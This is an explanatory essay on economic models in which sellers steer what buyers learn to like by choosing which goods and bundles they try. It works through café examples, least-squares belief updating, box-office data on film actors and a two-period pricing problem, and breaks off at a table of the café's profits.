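# How sellers can steer what buyers learn to like by choosing what they try, and what it costs

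## Buyers who learn by trying, and sellers who choose what they try

People often find out what they like only by trying things, and sellers often decide which things they try. For example, a supermarket chooses which brands to stock, and a streaming service chooses which song to play next. These choices affect the day's sales and also what buyers believe about their own tastes, which affects what they will pay for later.

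In *Essays in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Zeyveld (2025) introduces a study of a regional supermarket chain with the example of a shopper who orders Häagen-Dazs vanilla ice cream online, to collect by car. The supermarket runs out before a worker gathers the order, so the worker bags Halo Top vanilla instead. The shopper can buy the substitute at its own price, or refuse it and go home without ice cream. A shopper who accepts, and who has never eaten Halo Top, learns whether they like the brand but learns little about vanilla. Some will like it more than they expected and order it again. If the store earns more on Halo Top than on Häagen-Dazs, it has a reason to pick that substitute even when the shopper would be more likely to accept a different one.

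Call the person who learns by consuming the buyer, and the firm or platform that chooses what that person gets to try the seller.

### Goods that buyers can judge only in use

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of a product into those a buyer can check before paying and those a buyer can discover only afterwards. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a "search quality" and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an "experience quality". The later term "experience good" means a product whose value to the buyer becomes known only through use. Nelson argues that, for experience qualities, the buyer's main influence over the seller is the decision whether to buy again. That decision can penalize a bad product that people have tried, but it can't help a good product that they never try.

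A buyer may not know whether a brand of tuna is good, or whether they like tuna at all. Reviews and friends' advice can help with the first question, but much less with the second. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) present the central model for this subject, in which a seller designs the experiences from which a buyer learns. They distinguish unknown quality from unknown taste, but their mathematics covers both, because the number assigned to a good can represent either its quality or how much one person likes it.

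### Discovered preferences

Economists normally assume that people know what they like. *The Instability of Preferences*, by Bronk and Beckert, describes the usual version of this assumption, in which preferences originate outside the economic model, are consistent with one another, don't depend on context and can be seen in past choices. On this view, someone who buys a bus ticket instead of taking a taxi prefers the bus.

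Charles Plott offered a different starting point in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His "discovered preference hypothesis" is that people may have stable tastes but not know them until they learn them through experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig turn this into a formal theory in *Preference Discovery* (2017) and illustrate it with celeriac. One of the three had always assumed she would dislike it, but when she finally ate some, she liked it very much. She suspects she is missing out on other vegetables for the same reason.

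The celeriac story illustrates an asymmetry that is important to the theory. A buyer who wrongly expects to like something will try it and correct the mistake, but one who wrongly expects to dislike it won't try it and so stays mistaken. Over time, the errors that remain are mostly pessimistic ones about untried goods. Choices still settle down, because a person who has stopped trying new things has stopped learning, and to an observer this looks just like a person who knows what they like. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) attribute the problem to the fact that trying a new item means giving up something else, often a known pleasure. They expect less discovery among people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, and for goods that are rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities.

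An online experiment, also titled *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), provides some support. Over repeated rounds, 646 people spent a budget on imaginary fruits whose values they could at first only guess. Among those who played twenty rounds, about half had tried every fruit by the end, but three quarters chose nothing new in the last five rounds. The software revealed a fruit's exact value after a single unit, so the experiment tests what people are willing to try but not how they work out their own reactions.

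This matters for judging sellers because buyers left alone end up with comfortable habits and some false beliefs about the shop's other products. A seller who puts an unfamiliar tub in the bag may be correcting one of those beliefs.

### Learned, changed and persuaded preferences

Suppose the shopper accepts the Halo Top and keeps buying it for months. They may have discovered a liking for it that they already had. Their taste may have changed, either because they grew fond of what they ate regularly or because they tired of Häagen-Dazs. Or Halo Top may have launched a marketing campaign that month. Zeyveld considers boredom and marketing as rival explanations, along with the store's app, which puts accepted substitutes on a "buy it again" list where one click repeats the purchase. Writers on this subject often group these explanations together as influence, although they are quite different.

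When a buyer learns about a fixed taste, their belief about the taste changes but the taste stays the same. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, gives the example of Alice, who knows how she feels about buses and has never used Uber. She expects to prefer the bus, but if she will face the same choice for weeks, she may still take an Uber once because what she learns will help her choose on later journeys. If she thinks her tastes for Uber and its rival Lyft are related, a Lyft ride would also teach her something about how much she would like Uber.

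Habit and familiarity change the taste itself. Someone who hears a song thirty times may come to enjoy it, and the enjoyment is real, but they haven't discovered a liking they already had. Cooke distinguishes this from the informational channel, and notes that in other models today's consumption changes tomorrow's preferences directly, for instance through a desire for variety.

Messages can change buyers' beliefs about a product without their consuming it, but Nelson thought that messages carry little direct information about experience goods. Buyers can trust an advertisement that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs, since a maker who lied about that would gain little and lose repeat customers. They learn nothing from the claim that it is the most soothing remedy, because the maker would have reason to say so even if it were the least soothing. They can still learn something from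 the fact that the brand advertises, because, he argues, better brands have more reason to do so. A seller who chooses what buyers try needs no message. The buyer eats the ice cream and judges it honestly, but draws conclusions from trials the seller selected.

The central model assumes that buyers are learning about fixed tastes, which gives it a single standard for measuring harm. Delaney and colleagues define the buyer's loss as the satisfaction they could have had from the goods within reach, had they known their tastes, minus the satisfaction they get from what they chose. They use the same true tastes to measure both amounts. If tastes change, the standard changes too. Suppose a person disliked olives in January, ate them weekly because a meal service kept sending them, and loves them by June. By their January tastes, the service gave them months of bad dinners, but by their June tastes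 it benefited them. With persuasion, a complaint depends largely on whether the message was true or misleading, which is a separate question from whether the buyer's sample of experiences was fair.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of behavioural welfare economics, challenges the use of true preferences as a yardstick. It rejects the idea that a rational agent with stable preferences lies behind a person's mistaken choices as psychologically and philosophically problematic. Della Lena and colleagues partly answer this critique. Psychologists often take shifting and locally inconsistent evaluations as a sign that people construct preferences on the spot, but such evaluations also appear in their model, where tastes are fixed and the buyer reasons well from tangled experience. This shows that unstable evaluations are compatible with fixed tastes, but not that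 tastes are fixed. The assumption of fixed tastes seems safest for products like packaged snacks, which Zeyveld expects people to need far less experience to judge than cars or computers. It seems weaker for music or news, where repeated exposure plausibly forms the taste.

### A wrong guess about two goods

Suppose a coffee and a pastry each add 1.0 to a café customer's satisfaction. These values are the customer's true preferences, which economists write as β. The customer doesn't know them and relies instead on estimated preferences, written β̂, which are best guesses from past experience. Here the estimates are 1.2 for coffee and 0.8 for pastry. The estimation error is the estimate minus the true value, so it is +0.2 for coffee, which the customer overvalues, and −0.2 for pastry, which the customer undervalues.

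Learning runs through the consumption surprise, meaning the satisfaction the customer experiences minus the satisfaction they expected.

| What the customer has | Expected satisfaction | Actual satisfaction, on average | Consumption surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coffee | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A pastry | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| A coffee and a pastry together | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The averages matter because any one visit includes some luck, such as a burnt batch or a good mood. A customer who drinks the coffee alone is disappointed and lowers their opinion of it, while one who eats the pastry alone is pleased and raises theirs, so both move towards the truth. The customer who always has the set gets, on average, exactly what they expected, so they have no reason to revise either opinion. They can buy it every morning for a year and still believe that the coffee is worth 1.2. A bundle whose errors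 cancel in this way is called a zero-surprise bundle.

The café doesn't lose a sale because of this error, since the set is worth 2.0 to the customer either way. The error starts to hurt the customer when the café sells them the coffee alone for 1.2.

Other proportions can lead the customer to overrate coffee even more than they already do. With one coffee and two pastries, they expect 2.8 and get 3.0. They may credit some of the extra 0.2 to the coffee, depending on which goods they have had together before and in what amounts.

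### Ordinary reasons to bundle

Economists have long explained bundling by motives that apply just as well when buyers know their tastes perfectly. A café that sells coffee and pastry as a set may therefore not be trying to steer what its customers learn to like.

One motive for bundling is price discrimination, which Della Lena and colleagues trace to Adams and Yellen in 1976. Suppose one customer values a word processor at 100 and a spreadsheet at 40, and another customer has the opposite values. A firm that sells the programs separately earns the most by charging 100 for each, which sells one of each and brings in 200. If it sells only the pair, at 140, both customers buy and it earns 280. The bundle evens out the differences between customers, so one price captures more of what each would pay. Another motive, which Nalebuff analysed in 2004, is to keep rivals out. A newcomer with a good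 spreadsheet and nothing else will struggle to sell it to people who already have one in the package.

Sellers can also have an informational motive for bundling, because a bundle determines which experiences buyers learn from. It can lead buyers to try a product they would have ignored or keep them from trying a rival's, and Della Lena and colleagues illustrate both effects with Microsoft. Many people first bought the Office suite for Word and thought little of Excel or PowerPoint, but once the programs were on their computers, they used them and came to value them more. When Microsoft installed Internet Explorer with Windows in the 1990s, users had less reason to try Netscape's rival browser, and they judged Explorer as part of a package they were going to use anyway. These are interpretations of familiar cases, without measurements of what users believed before or after. The ordinary motives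 for bundling would explain both cases equally well, so a bundle alone is poor evidence that a seller is managing what buyers learn.

### Four links in a claim of harm

The claim that a seller harms buyers by choosing what they try combines four separate claims, any one of which can be false even if the other three are true.

1. *Exposure changes the buyer's estimates.* Repeat purchases alone don't establish this, since habit or a convenient button can produce them too. The evidence has to separate a revised opinion from these other causes, for example by comparing the buyer with a similar one who never got the trial. Zeyveld does this with shoppers who ordered the same product and collected it just before it ran out.

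2. *The seller can predict how the estimates will change.* A shop with good records knows what a customer has bought. It does not thereby know what the customer wrongly believes, and a zero-surprise bundle requires knowing the errors, or at least their proportions. A seller with less knowledge might still speed up or slow down learning in general.

3. *Steering pays.* The seller usually gives something up now for a gain later. Shoppers are more reluctant to accept substitutes from brands they have never bought, and a refusal earns the store nothing on that item. The buyer must also learn enough from the trial to change later purchases, and make those purchases from the same seller. In Zeyveld's simulations the supermarket could not noticeably raise its profits this way.

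4. *The buyer or society loses.* Profit for the seller doesn't settle this. A store that steers may hand over a tub that the shopper expects to like less than a familiar alternative, which is a cost on the day. If the shopper expects so little of it that they refuse, they get no ice cream and learn nothing. If they accept and find a new favourite, every later trip is better than it would have been. Zeyveld concludes that, for shoppers who would accept, theory alone cannot say whether steering leaves them better or worse off.

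## How the choice of bundles moves a buyer's estimates

To steer what a buyer learns, a seller has to predict how one experience will change the buyer's opinion of every good in the shop. Della Lena and colleagues make this possible by modeling the buyer as a statistician. After each experience, the buyer estimates their preferences by finding the values of the goods that best explain all the satisfaction they have had so far. People don't do this arithmetic when they shop, but a careful person with a perfect memory would reach the same conclusions, so any remaining error comes from the experiences themselves and not from careless thinking.

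### Satisfaction, history and surprise

In the model, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a bundle is

u = α + x′β + noise.

Here x lists how much of each good the bundle contains, and x′β is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by the good's true value. The baseline, α, is the satisfaction the buyer would have without any goods, such as the pleasure of sitting in the café. The noise is luck that averages zero, follows a bell curve with variance σ², and doesn't carry over from one visit to the next. The buyer knows α and has to work out β.

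Buyers estimate these values by least squares, choosing the ones that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and experienced satisfaction. The café customer who values pastry at 0.8 and coffee at 1.2, when both are really worth 1.0, might have reached those estimates after three visits. A pastry alone gave them 0.8 above the baseline, a coffee alone gave 1.2, and the two together gave 2.0. The pastry they had alone was worse than usual and the coffee was better than usual, but the customer can't know that. Values of 0.8 and 1.2 fit all three visits exactly, so they are the least-squares estimates.

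The co-occurrence matrix, Z, summarizes this history. With pastry listed before coffee, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), because the customer has had each good twice and the pair together once. Its inverse, W, has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplied by σ², the entries 2/3 give the variance of each estimate, which measures how unsure the customer should be about that good, and the entries −1/3 give the covariance between the two estimates. The covariance is negative because the two estimates have to add up to roughly what the set was worth, so if the customer's estimate for pastry is too low, their estimate for coffee is probably too high.

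When the buyer tries a new bundle, their estimates change as follows (Proposition 2 in the paper):

β̂(new) = β̂(old) + [Wx / (1 + x′Wx)] × surprise.

The surprise is a single number, which the term Wx divides among the goods according to how closely each estimate is tied to what was in the bundle. The term x′Wx measures how unsure the buyer was about the whole bundle, relative to the size of ordinary luck. The larger it is, the more of the surprise the buyer puts down to misjudgment rather than luck. For a coffee alone, x′Wx is 2/3, so the customer attributes 40 per cent of any surprise to having misjudged the coffee and the rest to luck. After a hundred coffees, they would attribute almost all of it to luck.

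The formula also describes a buyer who starts with bell-shaped beliefs about each good and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. The results therefore don't require the buyer to learn in a crude or irrational way.

### Opinions about goods the buyer didn't consume

A surprise can change a buyer's estimates of goods that weren't in the bundle. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate this with four goods in a line. The buyer has tried each good once alone, and has tried goods 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 together. The buyer then tries good 1 alone again, and it is better than expected by 1. Under the formula, the four estimates change by (13, −5, 2, −1)/34, or about +0.38, −0.15, +0.06 and −0.03.

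When a buyer learns that good 1 is better than they thought, they reinterpret their past experience with bundles. They attribute more of their enjoyment of goods 1 and 2 together to good 1, and less to good 2. This raises their estimate of good 3, which they tried with good 2, and in turn lowers their estimate of good 4, which they tried with good 3. The effect weakens with each step and its sign alternates.

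A surprise about one good changes the buyer's estimate of another only if a series of shared bundles connects the two. When two kinds of component are always used together, as hardware and software are, good news about one piece of hardware raises the buyer's opinion of other hardware and lowers their opinion of the software. For example, a buyer who learns that their laptop has an excellent processor will think less of the programs they ran on it.

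Psychologists have used nearly the same rule, known in engineering as the Kalman filter, to explain how animals learn which signals predict food. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) applies it to an effect called backward blocking. An animal learns that two signals together predict a reward, and then that one of them predicts it alone. Afterwards it responds less to the other signal, even though that signal was absent the second time. The older and very influential Rescorla-Wagner model can't explain this, because in that model animals revise their beliefs only about signals that are present. In Gershman's account, as in the café, learning about two things together creates a negative link between their estimates, so later evidence about one changes the estimate of the other.

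People show something similar, at least with pictures. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, ran two online experiments and analysed 50 participants in each. Participants saw one or two pictures, then another that they had to classify as electronic or not. They answered faster when they had learned to expect that last picture. In one experiment, pictures A and B first appeared together before picture X, and later A appeared alone before X. For comparison pictures that had no later stage, participants answered about 10 milliseconds faster when the expected picture followed than when an unexpected one did. This advantage disappeared for B, even though B was not shown in the later stage.

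The other experiment reversed the order of the lessons, and B kept its advantage, which was even larger than for the comparison pictures. Under least squares, the order of experiences should not affect the estimates. The results therefore support the revaluation of absent items, which the model of buyers needs, but count against its assumption that only the content of past experience matters. The evidence is also indirect, because it consists of differences of a few milliseconds in sorting pictures rather than judgments about coffee.

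### Freezing an error and enlarging it

The average surprise from a bundle is −x′Δβ, where Δβ lists the estimation errors. Suppose the café can serve the customer tasting portions in any proportion. The table shows the average effect of one tasting after the three earlier visits.

| Amount of pastry and coffee | Expected surprise | Change in pastry estimate | Change in coffee estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
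| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.04 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.16 | +0.061 | −0.025 |

The equal mix of coffee and pastry doesn't surprise the customer. With slightly more pastry, they are pleasantly surprised but can't tell which good caused it, so they credit both and overvalue coffee a little more than before. When the tasting is nearly all pastry, the source is obvious, and they raise their estimate of pastry. They also lower their estimate of coffee, because they now credit pastry with more of their enjoyment on the earlier visit when they had both, and both errors shrink.

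Proposition 3 generalizes the table to any bundle that combines an overvalued good with an undervalued one:

- If the errors cancel, so that the amount of the undervalued good times its undervaluation equals the amount of the overvalued good times its overvaluation, the buyer's estimates stay the same on average.
- If the bundle contains more of the undervalued good than that, the surprise is positive. Both estimates then rise if W links the two goods positively. If W links them negatively, both rise only when the bundle is fairly balanced. To be exact, call the overvalued good i and the undervalued good j. The amount of j divided by the amount of i must lie between |w_ij|/w_jj and w_ii/|w_ij|, where w_ij is the entry of W that links the two goods and w_ii and w_jj are their own entries.

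For the café customer these limits are ½ and 2, and the errors cancel at a ratio of 1. Both estimates rise when the bundle has between one and two parts pastry to one part coffee. At two pastries and one coffee, only the pastry estimate rises, and the coffee estimate stays at 1.2. A bundle with slightly more coffee than pastry disappoints the customer and lowers both estimates, including the one for pastry, which was already too low. A positive link between goods can't arise from two goods alone, at least when a seller serves only positive amounts. It requires a third good that has accompanied both, like good 2 in the line, which connects goods 1 and 3.

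Della Lena and colleagues correctly conclude that bundling can make overvalued goods even more overvalued, but the effect in this example is tiny. If the two amounts have to add up to one, the most effective tasting is about 58 per cent pastry, and it increases the error on coffee by only about 1.2 per cent. The customer's error on pastry shrinks several times as fast as their error on coffee grows. Bigger portions and repeated tastings have a larger effect, but, leaving luck aside, no series of bundles can raise the error on coffee from 0.2 to more than about 0.215. Every new experience is evidence about the true values, so a seller can shift error from one good to another only while reducing the total error, where the total weights each mix of goods by how much the buyer already knew about it.

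Luck would also hide a push this small. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.1, it moves the coffee estimate up or down by about 0.006 in a single 60:40 tasting, more than twice the average push of 0.002.

When a buyer badly underrates the companion good, a bundle can make them overrate the other good even more. Suppose a customer with the same history undervalues pastry by 0.4 and overvalues coffee by 0.1. One ordinary set, a whole coffee and a whole pastry, gives an average surprise of +0.3 and raises both estimates by 0.06. The error on coffee grows by 60 per cent in one visit, from 0.1 to 0.16. So a seller who wants to inflate a good's reputation does best to serve it with something the buyer underrates. The model also applies to teams, where the "goods" are people and a mediocre colleague gains a reputation by working with an underrated one.

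The café can preserve an error more easily than enlarge it, because it doesn't have to recalculate the right proportions after each visit. If the customer with errors of 0.2 each way always buys the set, a good morning raises both estimates by the same amount and a bad morning lowers both by the same amount, so the gap of 0.4 between the errors never closes.

The estimates stay frozen only if the customer never has either good by itself. After a hundred sets, they know very accurately what coffee and pastry are worth together, but still very little about how that value divides between the two. If they then drink one coffee alone somewhere else, the average disappointment of 0.2 moves both estimates about a third of the way to the truth, lowering coffee by 0.067 and raising pastry by 0.066. Before the hundred sets, the same coffee would have lowered the coffee estimate by 0.08 and raised the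 pastry estimate by 0.04. Buying the set repeatedly has preserved the error but made it no harder to correct. A seller who relies on a zero-surprise bundle therefore needs control over nearly everything the buyer tries, including what they try elsewhere.

### When a buyer eventually learns everything

For the buyer's errors to disappear in the long run, information must keep growing in every direction (Proposition 4). A direction is any mix of goods, including contrasts such as "one more pastry and one less coffee". Trying each good repeatedly isn't enough. A customer who has a coffee and a pastry every day keeps learning how much she likes the two together, but gets no information about how much she prefers one to the other. Learning also fails if the seller drops a good from the range before the buyer has judged it.

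The same proposition limits how fast the buyer can learn. Suppose each bundle has length one, meaning that the squares of its amounts add up to one. After t experiences with n goods, the expected total of the squared errors is at least σ²n²/t. The buyer's total information, as defined in the proof, is then always t. The sum of squared errors is smallest when the buyer spreads this information evenly, with t/n in each of the n directions. Trying the goods one at a time in equal rotation achieves this even spread. Because the bound grows with the square of n, a buyer who faces twice as many goods needs four times as many experiences to bring the total down to the same level.

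Della Lena and colleagues infer that bundling always slows learning compared with single goods, but this depends on the rule about length. Under that rule, a bundle with two goods in equal amounts contains only about 0.71 of each, whereas a real café serves whole portions. If a customer tries three goods alone, one per visit, each estimate has a variance of σ². If the customer instead spends the three visits trying the three possible pairs, in whole portions, the variance is only 0.75σ², because each good appears twice and the pairs overlap in different ways. With portions of 0.71, the variance would be 1.5σ², and single goods would again be better. Statisticians have likewise long known that weighing several objects in well-chosen groups can often give more precise estimates than weighing each one alone. Buyers can therefore learn quickly from varied bundles, and the danger lies in bundles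 that always have the same composition.

A more technical problem affects the claim that the buyer's estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero over many buyers with the same purchase history. Any single buyer, like the café customer, still has an error that a seller can target. The proof treats the sequence of bundles as given, but a seller who targets the buyer's current error is reacting to the past luck that produced it.

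Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, study least squares when each observation can depend on earlier results. They cite a theorem by Lai and Wei that guarantees the estimates converge to the truth under a somewhat stronger condition. The logarithm of the information about the best-known direction must become negligible compared with the information about the worst-known one. They also simulate a program that chooses repeatedly between two options of equal value and usually picks the one that has done better so far. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 choices each, the errors of the estimates didn't follow a bell curve, and earlier studies that they cite found that rules of this kind bias the estimates. As in the celeriac story, an option that does badly at first by chance gets few further trials, so its low estimate persists. The error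 formula in Proposition 4 is therefore exact for a fixed schedule of bundles but only approximate for a seller who keeps adjusting them.

### A seller who knows only what the buyer has tried

So far the seller has needed to know both the buyer's true tastes and their mistaken ones. Della Lena and colleagues also use the eigenvectors of Z to work out what a seller could do with the purchase history alone.

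An eigenvector is a particular mix of goods, and a history with n goods has n of them. The buyer's uncertainty about each mix is separate from their uncertainty about the others, which makes the mixes useful. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much experience the buyer has had of that mix. In the café, "a coffee plus a pastry" has an eigenvalue of 3, and "a pastry minus a coffee" has an eigenvalue of 1. The variance of the customer's estimate of a mix is σ² divided by its eigenvalue, so their estimate of the sum has a third of the variance of their estimate of the contrast. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 3. It is 1 when the buyer knows every mix equally well, and it rises as their knowledge becomes more uneven.

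The popularity-biased bundle is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the mix the buyer already knows best. The correlation-breaking bundle is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the mix they know least. Proposition 5 shows that, among bundles of length one, the popularity-biased bundle reduces the buyer's expected squared error the least and the correlation-breaking bundle reduces it the most. The paper calls these designs "robust" because neither requires any knowledge of the buyer's tastes.

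In the four-good line, the popularity-biased bundle contains the goods in the proportions 1, 2.41, 2.41 and 1. It gives the most weight to the two middle goods, which have appeared with other goods the most. The correlation-breaking bundle has the proportions −1, 1, −1 and 1. The table compares both bundles with trying good 1 alone.

| Next bundle (length one) | Condition number afterwards | Expected total squared error afterwards |
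|---|---|---|
| None | 4.41 | 2.19σ² |
| Popularity-biased | 5.41 | 2.15σ² |
| Good 1 alone | 4.04 | 1.91σ² |
| Correlation-breaking | 2.78 | 1.69σ² |

The buyer learns something from the popularity-biased bundle, but less than from any alternative of the same length. If the seller offers it forever, the buyer becomes extremely sure about one mix but learns nothing more about the other three. The condition number therefore grows without limit, and the expected squared error never falls below about 1.96σ².

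The correlation-breaking bundle works less well when repeated. Once the buyer has tried it, they may know some other mix least, so a seller who wants to teach has to recalculate the bundle each time. One of the paper's simulations has two goods worth 1.0 each, initial estimates of 0.9 and 1.2, and no random variation. With the café history, repeating the popularity-biased bundle would bring these estimates to 0.85 and 1.15. The buyer would then value the pair correctly but undervalue the less favoured good more than at the start. Repeating the original correlation-breaking bundle would bring both estimates to 1.05, much closer to the truth but still too high. Alternating single goods brings both to 1.0.

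These designs face two practical obstacles. First, the correlation-breaking bundle usually contains negative amounts of some goods, which a café cannot serve. Negative amounts make sense when the "goods" are attributes that a maker can turn up or down from a standard design, as with a pullover that has more cotton and less wool. A shop can only approximate the bundle, for example by combining goods that the buyer has rarely had together. In the line example, serving goods 2 and 4 together in equal amounts would reduce the expected squared error to 1.86σ², slightly lower than the error with good 1 alone. Second, Z includes everything the buyer has experienced, but a shop has records only of what the buyer bought there.

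Della Lena and colleagues link the popularity-biased bundle to "Top 10" lists and bestseller rankings, which promote what is already popular. The comparison is loose because the bundle's effect comes from repeating a familiar combination of goods in specific proportions, while a list can lead someone to try one popular good by itself. In the line example, good 2 is one of the two most popular goods, yet trying it alone reduces the expected squared error by 0.22σ², five times as much as the popularity-biased bundle does. The comparison works better if each film or song is the bundle and its attributes are the goods, because hits may well repeat the same combination of attributes. How strongly real recommenders favour popular items is a separate question that requires data from live platforms.

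### Film stars as goods

To illustrate their method with real data, Della Lena and colleagues treat films as bundles, actors as goods, and inflation-adjusted box-office earnings as the "satisfaction" of a single worldwide audience. Their sample, from the film database IMDb, contains 680 films released between 1964 and 2020, featuring 121 actors who each appear in at least six films with earnings data. The estimate for an actor is the amount that the actor seems to add to a film's earnings. Over the whole period, Julie Andrews has the highest estimate, at $260 million on top of a baseline of $279 million per film.

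The effects from the four-good example reappear in the film data. When *Thor: Ragnarok* came out in 2017 with Cate Blanchett in the cast, her estimate jumped. The estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell, and the estimate for Samuel L. Jackson rose. None of these three is counted in that film's cast in the data, but chains of shared films connect them to Blanchett. The data are least informative about a mix that is essentially William Shatner minus Leonard Nimoy. The two nearly always appeared together in the *Star Trek* films, so the researchers can't tell from earnings which of them drew the audience. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appeared in exactly the same films in the sample, so it was impossible to separate their effects, and the researchers had to drop one of them.

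As the researchers say, the exercise illustrates the model and doesn't test it. They computed the estimates by least squares, so the estimates had to move this way whatever audiences thought. Nobody measured what viewers believed about Downey before or after the *Thor* film. Box-office earnings are also an odd measure of satisfaction, because people buy tickets before seeing the film, so earnings partly reflect their expectations. A test would record buyers' opinions of goods they had not just consumed and check whether those opinions moved in the predicted direction.

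### What changes when the assumptions do

The model assumes that satisfaction is linear, so a third coffee adds as much as the first, and a coffee is worth the same with or without a pastry. Della Lena and colleagues relax the second restriction by treating each pair of goods as an extra good with its own value, positive if the two go well together and negative if they clash. The number of values the buyer has to learn then grows quickly. With ten goods there are 55, one for each good and one for each of the 45 pairs.

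Zero-surprise bundles still exist in this version, but in different proportions. If the café customer also underrates the combination of coffee and pastry by 0.1, the bundle from which they learn nothing on average is about 44 per cent pastry instead of 50. Trying goods one at a time is no longer enough, because someone who always has the pastry and the coffee on separate days never finds out that they go well together. The buyer has to try pairs too. The results on popularity-biased and correlation-breaking bundles also weaken. A seller can choose how much coffee and pastry to serve but can't separately choose how much of the combination, so they generally can't offer the ideal bundle. Della Lena and colleagues suggest using the eigenvectors for the goods without the pairs as a second best, and expect this to work well only if the pairs matter little.

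The buyer is assumed to know the baseline, α, and a mistake about it biases their estimates of the goods. Suppose a customer doesn't realize how much they enjoy sitting in the café, and so underestimates α by 0.1. With the three-visit history, least squares then adds about 0.07 to the estimate of each good, because the customer credits the food with some of the pleasure of the room. No number of further visits of the same kind will correct this. The customer will always be willing to pay a little too much for the coffee, and the café doesn't have to manipulate any bundles to benefit. Zero-surprise bundles remain possible, but their proportions have to offset the mistaken baseline as well as the errors about the goods.

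A more careful customer would estimate the baseline along with everything else. The model then works much as before, except that learning depends on how each bundle differs from the average bundle. Rotating single goods, the fastest schedule for teaching a buyer who knows the baseline, never fully teaches this customer. If every visit includes exactly one item, the customer learns the value of the room plus a coffee and of the room plus a pastry, but can't separate the value of the room from that of either item. To do that, they need visits with different numbers of items, such as one with both or one with neither.

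The model assumes that the seller knows the buyer's true tastes even though the buyer doesn't, which may seem implausible. Della Lena and colleagues reply that the buyer can represent the average of many people with the same history, and that a firm can learn about this average through surveys and market experiments. This is reasonable, but it weakens the results on targeting. If half the customers overvalue the set by 0.3 and the other half undervalue it by 0.3, the set brings no surprise on average, and the average estimates don't change. But every customer is surprised and learns. To keep particular people's errors unchanged, the seller has to know what those errors are.

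The buyer in the model is also passive. They accept any bundle priced at or below what they think it is worth, and never ask why the seller chose it. If the café knows its customers' tastes and always insists on selling the set, a suspicious customer might conclude that the coffee wouldn't impress them on its own. The offer would then be evidence, which the least-squares formula leaves out. A buyer might also seek out information, for instance by ordering the coffee alone once.

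*Bundling against Learning* (2025) studies a buyer who chooses what to find out while facing a seller who bundles. In equilibrium, the buyer looks for information that moves their opinions of the goods in the same direction, such as how much they value the firm or the technology its products share. In the café, by contrast, sharing a bundle makes the two estimates move in opposite directions, and the customer stays confused about how the goods differ because they never try to find out. The model of Della Lena and colleagues therefore fits best where buyers give little thought to why they are getting a particular bundle and have little reason to experiment. This may be truer of a playlist or a box of groceries than of a car purchase.

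## When steering a buyer's learning pays the seller

Changing a buyer's estimates profits a seller only if it brings in more later than it costs today. It usually costs something, because the bundle that changes the estimates in the seller's favor is rarely the one that earns the most now. Della Lena and colleagues study this trade-off for a monopolist (a seller without rivals) who serves one buyer over two periods.

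### The two-period problem

Each unit of good i costs the seller γᵢ to supply. The buyer accepts any price up to the estimated value of the bundle, x′β̂, so the seller charges exactly that. The seller therefore chooses the bundles x₁ and x₂ to maximize

x₁′(β̂₀ − γ) + δ × the expected value of x₂′(β̂₁ − γ).

Here β̂₀ is the buyer's initial belief and β̂₁ is their belief after consuming x₁. The absolute values of the amounts in each bundle add up to one. The weight δ is how much later profit matters relative to profit now, and it can be above 1, for instance because the later period lasts longer.

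The later period is the last, so by then the seller has no reason to encourage or prevent learning. It sells the good with the largest estimated margin, which is the buyer's estimated value minus the cost. The seller has to consider learning only when it chooses the first bundle, which earns its own profit and also determines the prices the seller can charge afterwards. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of a printer maker that sells its printers with starter cartridges and earns most of its profit later from replacement cartridges.

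Proposition 6 describes the best first bundle for a seller who knows the buyer's true tastes and their mistaken ones, and who cares enough about the future, when luck plays little part. The favourite is the good with the largest estimated margin. A good's true margin is its true value minus its cost.

- *No conflict.* The favourite also has the largest true margin. If the buyer doesn't overvalue it, the seller sells it in both periods. If the buyer does overvalue it, selling it alone would disappoint them and lower its later price, so the seller may start with a bundle that protects the estimate.
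- *Manipulation.* Another good has the largest true margin, but the favourite's estimated margin is larger still. The seller starts with a bundle that preserves or raises the buyer's opinion of the favourite, and then sells the favourite.
- *Discovery.* Another good has a true margin larger than the favourite's estimated margin. The seller starts with a bundle that raises the buyer's opinion of that good, and then sells it.

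In the discovery case, a buyer underrates a profitable product and so doesn't buy it. The seller makes money by correcting that mistake, and has as much reason to correct it as the buyer does.

### What the café earns

After the same three visits, the café customer values pastry at 0.8 and coffee at 1.2, though each is worth 1.0. Suppose a pastry costs the café 0.45 and a coffee 0.50.

| | Estimated value | Cost | Estimated margin | True margin |
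|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Coffee | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Coffee is the favourite, but pastry has the larger true margin. Since 0.70 is more than 0.55, this is the manipulation case. The next table gives the average result of several opening moves. After each one, the café does best by selling coffee.

| What the café sells first | Profit now | Price of coffee later | Total profit |
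|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.70 + 0.62δ |
| Four fifths coffee, one fifth pastry | 0.63 | 1.158 | 0.63 + 0.658δ |
| Half coffee, half pastry | 0.525 | 1.20 | 0.525 + 0.70δ |
| Pastry | 0.35 | 1.16 | 0.35 + 0.66δ |

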